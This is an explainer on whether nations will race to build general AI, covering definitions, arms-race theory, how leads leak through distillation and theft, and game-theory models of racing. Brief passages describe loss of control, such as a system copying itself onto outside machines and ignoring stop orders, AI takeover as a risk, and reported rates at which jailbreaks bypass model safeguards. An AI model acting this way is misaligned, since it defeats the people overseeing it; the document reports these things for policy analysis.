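# Whether nations will race to build artificial general intelligence, and what could slow them

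## What a race to general AI is and what would count as one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called general AI, is AI that can do almost all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. In a race between nations to build it, governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, would develop it faster and take greater risks than they otherwise would, because each fears that the other will build it first. Scholars and officials disagree about whether such a race is coming or has already begun, and about what could slow it.

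Whether nations race matters mainly because a race could leave too little time for safety work. Developers know much more about making AI systems capable than about controlling them, and the research and testing that might close that gap take months or years. A developer with a rival close behind may skip them. According to a short entry on AI arms races on LessWrong, an online forum with a long interest in AI risk, a group has a reason to give up safety for speed if it gets the benefits of building powerful AI while the whole world bears the risks. That premise is only partly true, since a government that built something uncontrollable would suffer too, but it would still tend to ignore the harm to other countries.

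*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains opposing views on whether haste is the main danger. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks developers will cut corners because safe AI is hard to build and being first brings an advantage. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries more about a long period before general AI arrives in which governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them. On that view, a fast race in which governments can see each other's progress could be safer than a slow, secretive one. But a race also gives each side a reason to hide its progress. Kreps acknowledges this and calls it a "genuine prisoner's dilemma", because a side that discloses its progress loses out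 if the other does not.

### The terms, and a finish line that is hard to find

An example of general AI would be a single system that could keep a firm's accounts, write its software, draft its lawsuits and then learn a job nobody had trained it for, doing each as well as the people who do these jobs now. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in almost all mental work, such as a system that could do a decade of the world's medical research in a month and was as far ahead in law and engineering. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, as GPT-6 Astra was when OpenAI released it in September 2026. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, such as Nvidia's AI processors.

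Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. An example would be a system that copies itself onto machines its developer does not own and keeps running after the developer orders it to stop. The International AI Safety Report links such cases to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, found that some writers apply the term to failures that already happen and others only to cases with no clear way to regain control. Apollo therefore proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

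"Super intelligence" recently acquired a second meaning in the US government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the legal definition stayed the same, though the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new one. So when an American official speaks of leading the world in "Super Intelligence", the term may refer only to ordinary AI such as chatbots.

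It is harder to say where general AI begins. Mark Gubrud, who first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that needs a human mind. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. It became the title of a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel, which emphasized autonomy and learning to solve unforeseen problems. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), want to replace such definitions with measurement. They list ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and would compare a system's score on each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This still doesn't settle which scores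 would count as general AI. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, while one at the 99th percentile would match nearly everybody. A government could aim for either, and the two might be reached years apart.

Other definitions give different answers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a glaring weakness. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definition to assess the claim that existing systems are already AGI because they beat an educated adult at many mental tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on stages of capability, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions could not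 settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well have changed, but the finding that the definitions measure different things does not depend on them.

The dispute over what counts as AGI became concrete in September 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of GPT-6 Astra. Neither named a test, and no generally accepted one exists, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Agreeing on a test would only partly help, because scores can depend heavily on how the model is set up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the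 test, warns against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI.

Researchers looking at much the same systems disagree about whether AGI already exists, and some think it arrived some time ago. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On this view, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, would not call a system AGI if it has to read the whole internet to become clever. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still puts AGI two to three years off, and by Kanchwala's account in *'It's Soon'* would like to see an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knew only the physics of 1911 would have to discover general relativity.

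Lawmakers have not settled on a definition of AGI either. In July 2025, Senator Rounds introduced the U.S. Congress bill *S. 2604* (2025), which defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". People could disagree about which systems have that "potential". That December, Congress passed the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), which sets up a Pentagon committee very similar to the one in the bill, to study systems that "approach or achieve" AGI and rivals' pursuit of it. The enacted text does not define AGI.

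Because the definition of AGI is vague, a government cannot be sure whether it has lost the race or can safely slow down. It also has to decide how to interpret a foreign company's claim to have built AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the definitions come from the companies that build the systems. A company with shares to sell has reasons to declare AGI early, and a rival country's defence ministry might believe the claim anyway.

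### Arms races and the security dilemma

In an arms race, states build up their forces in response to each other. Two countries are in an arms race if each buys patrol boats because the other did, but not if each buys them to chase smugglers, however many they buy. Such a race need not end, since there is always a larger fleet to build. The contest to land people on the Moon, by contrast, had a finish line, and everyone could see who crossed it.

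A race to general AI would be partly a race to a finish line and partly an open-ended competition. There is a prize for reaching general AI, or governments may believe there is, but it is unclear exactly what counts as reaching it, and the competition may continue afterwards. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and a country that reached general AI first might immediately face a second race, to superintelligence.

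Competition over military uses of AI, such as drones that pick out their own targets, is separate from a race to general AI, although people often call both "the AI arms race". A state can lead the world in drones with narrow software that can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter, and a company can build general AI without intending to make a weapon. The two overlap because general AI could presumably design better drones. Even specialists use the word "race" loosely. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the contributors to their collection share no single meaning of it, and they cite an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

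States can slide into an arms race even if none of them wants to dominate. The political scientist Robert Jervis described how this happens in his 1978 work on the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, another feels less safe and responds in kind. Suppose country A trains a powerful model to find flaws in its power grid's software so that it can repair them. The same model could find flaws in country B's grid. Officials in B cannot see what the model is for, so they assume it is meant for an attack and start a larger project. Officials in A know their own intentions were peaceful, so they see B's project as aggression and expand theirs. Both countries end up spending more and feeling less safe.

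Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse than nuclear weapons did. Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but outsiders can hardly assess progress in AI because it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Private companies also do most of the leading work, and their timetables may have little to do with their governments' plans.

### Three tests and three levels

Nations are in a race to general AI when their governments aim at general AI itself, speed up because of each other, and accept extra risk to be first. Much of the competition in AI does not meet all three conditions.

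A government meets the test of aim if it is trying to build AGI, for example by budgeting for a system that could do most mental work. Subsidising data centres is not enough, because the government may want jobs, tax revenue or better hospital software instead. Ordering a study of AGI, as Congress did, shows interest but is not an attempt to build it.

Whether governments are speeding up because of each other depends on what each would do if its rival dropped out. Much AI investment is made for profit and would continue without a rival. Speeches are poor evidence of a government's motives, since officials who want a larger budget have an incentive to mention a foreign threat. A policy change soon after a rival's advance is better evidence, especially if the government had earlier resisted that change.

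Extra risk includes shorter testing, releasing a system with known faults, and using it early in weapons and intelligence work. The clearest signs so far come from companies. Brundage observed in 2025 that outside testers typically got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier firms had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that practice explains some of the difference. But OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had also each written into their policies that they might relax safeguards if others did. Governments may behave differently, and a country can meet one criterion for a race but not another. For example, it might hurry because of a rival and still test everything carefully. Game theorists have tried to work out when taking the extra risk would be rational.

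Races also differ in how involved governments are. At the lowest level, companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and governments mostly watch. At the next level, governments support their companies with cheap power, quick permits, public contracts or limits on what foreign rivals may buy, but the companies still own the models and decide what to train. At the highest level, the government owns and runs a crash programme, setting its pace with little regard for cost, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb.

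The race becomes harder to slow at each level. A single legislature can slow every company in its country. Once a government has backed those companies against a foreign rival, it has its own reason to leave them alone. A secret state programme has no investors who can pull out and no public that can object. A contest between companies alone is not a race between nations, but it can start one if a foreign government sees a company surge ahead and concludes that the state must be behind it.

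### Which side a friction slows

Friction is anything that slows development, intentionally or not. Examples include a shortage of electrical transformers and a law requiring safety tests. Friction's effect on a race depends on which countries it slows. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading country would reach general AI in 24 months and the second in 30. A one-year delay to both would leave the leader six months ahead. Delaying only the leader by a year would put it six months behind, and delaying only the second country would extend the lead to 18 months.

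| Who loses 12 months | Leader arrives (month) | Follower arrives (month) | General AI first exists (month) | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 24 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Both | 36 | 42 | 36 | 6 |
| Only the leader | 36 | 30 | 30 | 6, with the follower now ahead |
| Only the follower | 24 | 42 | 24 | 18 |

If something slows both countries by a year, general AI arrives a year later and the gap between them stays the same, so neither gains a new reason to hurry. Slowing only the leader by a year, when its lead is six months, delays general AI by just six months because the follower then gets there first. Even a longer delay to the leader can't postpone general AI by more than its original lead. A delay of five or six months to the leader alone would leave the two countries almost level, and each might then see the most to gain from skipping a test.

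Slowing only the follower does not delay general AI, which still arrives in month 24, but it widens the leader's lead from six months to eighteen. The leader could use the extra year to make its system safe or to get further ahead, and the friction does not determine which.

The calculations assume that the two sides develop independently, which is doubtful. A friction that slows the leader also partly slows a follower that learns from the leader's published research or trains its own models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Theft has a similar effect. Brundage judged in 2025 that the leading companies were far from being able to keep out skilled state hackers. He therefore expected other countries to stay close behind, limited mainly by the compute they had for adapting and running what they stole. If so, a shortage of chips would still hold a follower back even if secrecy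 failed.

Frictions can also lead a state to speed up because of its rival. When one state deliberately delays another, for instance by forbidding the sale of advanced chips, the target may see this as a hostile act and invest heavily in its own programme, which makes up some of the delay.

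## Why governments want to be first, and how long a lead lasts

A government may want to lead in AI for military advantage, for economic gain, for influence over international rules, or because it fears a rival getting there first. Being first matters much more for some of these reasons than for others.

A lead matters most in military affairs. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, argues that a government could deploy a new ability, such as autonomous targeting, within weeks of a model acquiring it. The paper's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and chain them together without human help. Anthropic released it only to selected partners in April 2026. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, China's government could have used it to get further into critical American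 infrastructure. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst saw a danger to China, comparing the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and China to a country still sharpening its swords.

More extreme hopes and fears concern nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes worries that superintelligence could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. A country that could do either would no longer have to fear retaliation.

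The economic gains could be enormous, but a country can get much of the benefit without being first. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Katzke and Futerman add in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a state's advantage might come from spreading general AI through its economy, whoever invented it.

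Anthropic also expects the countries that build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for how everyone else uses it. But the company concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

Fear can push a government to race even if it wants none of these things. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI, modelled on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Such a recommendation gives Chinese officials a reason to want their own programme, which is how the security dilemma works.

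### How a lead of months could grow

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next, more capable AI, could turn a short lead into a large advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries follow the same path six months apart, and that progress doubles in speed every six months because better models do more of the research. The leader gains 6 units of capability in its first six months, then 12, then 24, then 48. The gap between the countries always equals the leader's gains over the past six months, so it grows from 6 units to 48 in a year and a half, even though the follower remains six months behind.

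A country with more chips could increase its lead in months as well as in ability. Anthropic argues that a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more efficient methods, and that this feedback loop will strengthen as models do more AI research themselves. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this loop may have begun, because so much AI engineering now depends on coding agents.

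But the loop could also weaken. If each advance is harder to find than the last, the leader slows down while the follower, who still has easier advances to make, catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite an argument that adding compute and data already brings diminishing returns. They acknowledge that better algorithms might avoid this limit and still produce a large lead.

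### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2014 book on superintelligence, defined it as enough superiority to achieve "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it fairly, in four premises:

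1. It is technically feasible to build general AI soon.
2. A country that controls general AI while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing to build general AI, or is likely to.

Supporters of racing conclude that a government should speed up its own work, avoid rules that would slow it, and try to slow its competitors. Their argument rests only on national self-interest. Anyone who thinks a country has a moral duty to race must also claim that the world would be much better off if that country won.

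Many supporters of seeking a lead also argue that democracies need to be first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, and that AI could do this work instead. If so, a dictatorship that led the world in AI might be both harsher than earlier ones and much harder to remove.

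Anthropic also argues that a lead would improve safety. If Chinese developers were close behind, it says, American companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments might not dare to regulate. The company says that, as of 2025, only three of China's 13 top AI labs had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. In that test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go better if they had one.

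Supporters also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report, that researchers may need highly capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to control such models. Slowing development would then also slow safety research, so a pause would gain less than it seems to.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It also does not quite recommend a race. It rejects the idea of a finish line, and its main proposals, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, would slow China without requiring American developers to speed up.

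### Do the premises hold?

The claim that general AI is feasible soon has become easier to defend. Experts in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues write that many now expect general AI within a decade.

It is much less clear that general AI would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman think it could do so only through a sudden jump in military capability that defeated nuclear deterrence. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep up or interfere. Defeating deterrence would also be very hard, since a single undetected missile submarine could still destroy several cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

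Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the lead matters more than who crosses a particular threshold. In their example, which uses numbered levels of AI capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They also draw on historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, which suggests that general-purpose technologies seldom lead quickly to military dominance. An army needs many drones as well as clever designs for them, and progress in the robotics that could speed up manufacturing has been comparatively slow.

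Supporters can reply that self-improvement might put one country many levels ahead before its rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would be most likely to lose control during such rapid progress, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. This is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it will not persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control.

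Some disasters could follow whoever won the race, which is a problem for the premise that it matters crucially who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five: a takeover by AI with goals of its own, misuse by the people in control, a preventive war, a build-up of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the first. Preventing a war takes diplomacy, and preventing a gradual handover takes laws and institutions that are slow to build. But misuse depends on who is in charge, so this objection weakens the premise without refuting it.

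Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged in 2025 that no race to general AI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Unlike the other premises, this one is also something a government can make true, because by racing it gives its rival a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a government should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless, because they think no government could be certain of that. A supporter of racing might answer that nobody can be certain of a rival's restraint either, and that a country that wrongly relied on it might never recover.

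### Why the winner might lose too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if an American project threatened to put China permanently at America's mercy, China's leaders would have as strong a reason to stop it as Americans had to start it. China would have to act before the project succeeded, while its nuclear weapons still deterred the United States. Its leaders might think cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that had fallen behind in such a race regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

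They see three ways the leader might escape attack, none of them reassuring. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its project secret, but a rival could notice the electricity use, the construction and the movements of researchers. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a contest so close that the leader had no time for safety.

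Even if a project avoided war, its builders could still lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to yield a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with slower progress. Methods of control that worked on one system might then fail on a far stronger one a short time later. If the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that joined the race to protect democracy might stop being a democracy itself.

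The argument applies only to people who believe in the decisive advantage. A government can reject that belief and still want to be ahead, either for a general technological lead or for a stronger position in negotiations. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that such a government does not need to race to superintelligence. But its rival may not be able to tell whether it wants a general lead or a decisive advantage, especially when American companies speak of AI altering the balance of power.

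The danger of racing also does not always make restraint rational. Katzke and Futerman concede that a government would build superintelligence if it saw a 10% chance of losing control by doing so and a 20% chance that its rival would build it otherwise. They respond that governments can lower the chance of a rival building it by agreeing on restraint and checking that the other side complies.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and colleagues have proposed that countries keep the peace by threatening to attack any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, so that none tries to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain time but doubt it would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, leaving fewer obvious targets. If projects also became resistant to hacking and sabotage, countries could threaten them only with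 missiles.

### How a lead leaks away

A leader also has to keep what it has built from spreading. One way it can spread is distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the rival model's abilities without paying for the research behind them. Distillation requires only ordinary customer access, so the rival cannot easily prevent it while still selling its product.

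Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talented staff, gaps in American export controls and large-scale distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, denies copying and credits its own changes to the models' architecture. It also notes that Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, after American companies had tightened their defences. This release is evidence against the view that Chinese progress is all distillation, although answers that Chinese developers collected earlier could still have helped.

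Anyone who steals a model's learned parameters gets all its abilities at once, but needs the skill and the chips to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025, and a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to get them to level four or five. Key information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project.

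Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, because they know which methods worked and which failed. Published papers give similar knowledge to anyone who can understand them. Developers in a race would have reason to publish less, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this would also keep the public from seeing the developers' work.

A developer that releases an open-weight model gives its work away, and Chinese developers currently release the strongest ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. American companies can download Kimi K3.1 Pro too. This may not continue, since Anthropic sees signs that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private.

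Rivals may soon match a model even if its owner mostly keeps it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they found that GLM-5.3 also had a strong ability to build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic's limited release had given defenders a head start of a few months, during which they found more than 10,000 software flaws.

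### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Raschka measured the general gap using an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The gap is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that score. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. Kimi's score stayed the same, so the gap grew by a day for each day that passed.

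So the figure shows how long ago an ability first appeared and does not predict how long Kimi's developers would need to catch up with the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368. It also leaves out unreleased models. The real lead would be longer if American labs reached Kimi's score earlier in private, and shorter if there is a closed Chinese model stronger than Kimi.

The measured lead also depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Using its own index, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three months earlier.

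In cybersecurity the gap is longer. In October 2026, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months before. This estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute used different tests and older Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

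All these gaps are much shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. They could widen if Chinese developers ran short of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

### Why a close rival can tempt a leader to sprint

If a rival can match each advance within three to seven months, being first gives only a short advantage, and a crash programme to get ahead is worth less. The follower also has less reason to panic, since it will soon be able to acquire much of what the leader discovers, and do so cheaply.

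But a leader that is three months ahead can expect its rival to pass it if it stops for six months of safety tests. It could try to lengthen the lead by guarding its models better, but Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work may decide that it has to attack.

Leakage can slow a race or speed it up, depending largely on how fast governments expect AI to improve itself. A government has little reason to rush if it expects a three-month lead to yield only a slightly better model. But if it expects AI to do several years' research in those three months, it may believe it can get too far ahead to be caught before anyone copies its work, and would then see a close rival as a reason to start at once.

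## When racing is the rational choice: the game-theory models

A government deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do, while the rival makes the same guess about it. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A model gives each side a few options and a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how much that side values it. A pair of choices is stable, or an equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. A model can show what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense, but not what governments will actually do, because nobody knows the true payoffs.

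### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Most formal arguments about racing depend on the difference between two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In the trust game, often called the stag hunt, each side does best to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. In the original story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

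The same contest can be either game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. In a simplified example, two equally capable countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause, which means developing only as fast as full safety allows. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −C to both countries. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if either country races and zero if both pause. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a country that races alone wins 90% of the time.

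Suppose W = 1 and C = 1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good. If both countries pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A country that races alone wins safely 76.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.9), and subtracting 0.15 for the risk of catastrophe gives it an expected payoff of 0.615. The table lists country A's payoff first, then country B's.

| C = 1 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
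| A pauses | 0.500, 0.500 | −0.065, 0.615 |
| A races | 0.615, −0.065 | 0.275, 0.275 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.275 each, when they could have had 0.5 each.

Now suppose that a catastrophe would be three times as bad.

| C = 3 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.500, 0.500 | −0.365, 0.315 |
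| A races | 0.315, −0.365 | −0.025, −0.025 |

Racing is no longer the better choice against a country that pauses, because it gives a payoff of 0.315, compared with 0.5 for pausing too. But pausing is still the worse choice if the other country races. Mutual pause and mutual race are therefore both stable, which makes this a trust game.

With W = 1, one game changes to the other when C is about 1.77. With W = 0.5, it changes when C is only about 0.38. So if a government expects to do fairly well even if it loses, the threat of a much smaller disaster is enough to make it hold back, provided its rival does too.

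A government that wants to pause must also trust its rival to pause. At C = 3, it would need to be about 65% sure that its rival would pause, and at C = 10, about 22% sure. Greater fear of catastrophe reduces the trust a government needs, but never to zero. In this example a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so a country that knows its rival is racing can't make itself safer by stopping.

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

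In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model that many later ones draw on. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, instead of choosing between racing and pausing. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

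A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Capability mostly decides who wins when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when μ is small.

Disaster becomes likelier as enmity rises and as skill matters less. Adding teams usually makes it likelier too. More surprisingly, so does information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these results:

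| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% |

A leader that knows where its rivals stand takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know where anyone stands can't tell whether a small cut in safety would win it the race, so it has less reason to make one. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60% even when no team knows where anyone stands. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

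As an exception, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is low and skill counts for little. With enmity and μ (the importance of skill) both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when teams know everyone's capability and 78% when they know only their own.

The teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they see. The result therefore applies only to knowledge of how close a rival is, and doesn't address whether governments should be able to check that a rival is keeping a promise. It doesn't justify governments keeping each other uninformed in general. The model also leaves out any disaster worse than losing to a bitter enemy, although such a disaster is the main reason a government might want to stop.

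### When pausing is in a country's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat. Two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. The outcome depends on four variables: the capability gap, the winner's advantage W, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence C, and uncertainty σ. They put the risk from racing at 15%, a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

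In their model, unlike in the simplified example, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a country that pauses and still wins prevents the catastrophe. Pausing can therefore be worthwhile even against a rival that races.

Four "strategic worlds" follow. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both sides to race. In Trust, it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. In Safe Harmony, both sides fear catastrophe enough to pause.

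The appendix to the paper gives formulas for the borders between these worlds. For two equally capable countries they produce the following values of C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | A race is the only stable outcome below | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome above |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two values, the countries are in the Trust world. A smaller prize lowers both values. More uncertainty (σ) does too, because a country that races is then less sure of winning. One side always wins in the model, so σ measures how much the winner depends on luck, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A government that doubted superintelligence was possible might behave quite differently.

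A clear lead in capability makes the frontrunner more willing to pause, as supporters of a lead hope, but the laggard has to fear catastrophe more than an equal would before it will agree to pause. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2, on a scale where racing adds 0.15, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time. By the same formulas, both race if C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other.

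Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence shows what researchers and voters think, and a government can set up a safety institute without being willing to give up a lead. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper concedes that the room for a moratorium still looks small.

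### Slowing to the speed of safety

Real developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other for years, rather than choosing once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a contest between two firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

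No disaster can strike while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which a disaster might strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard can grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

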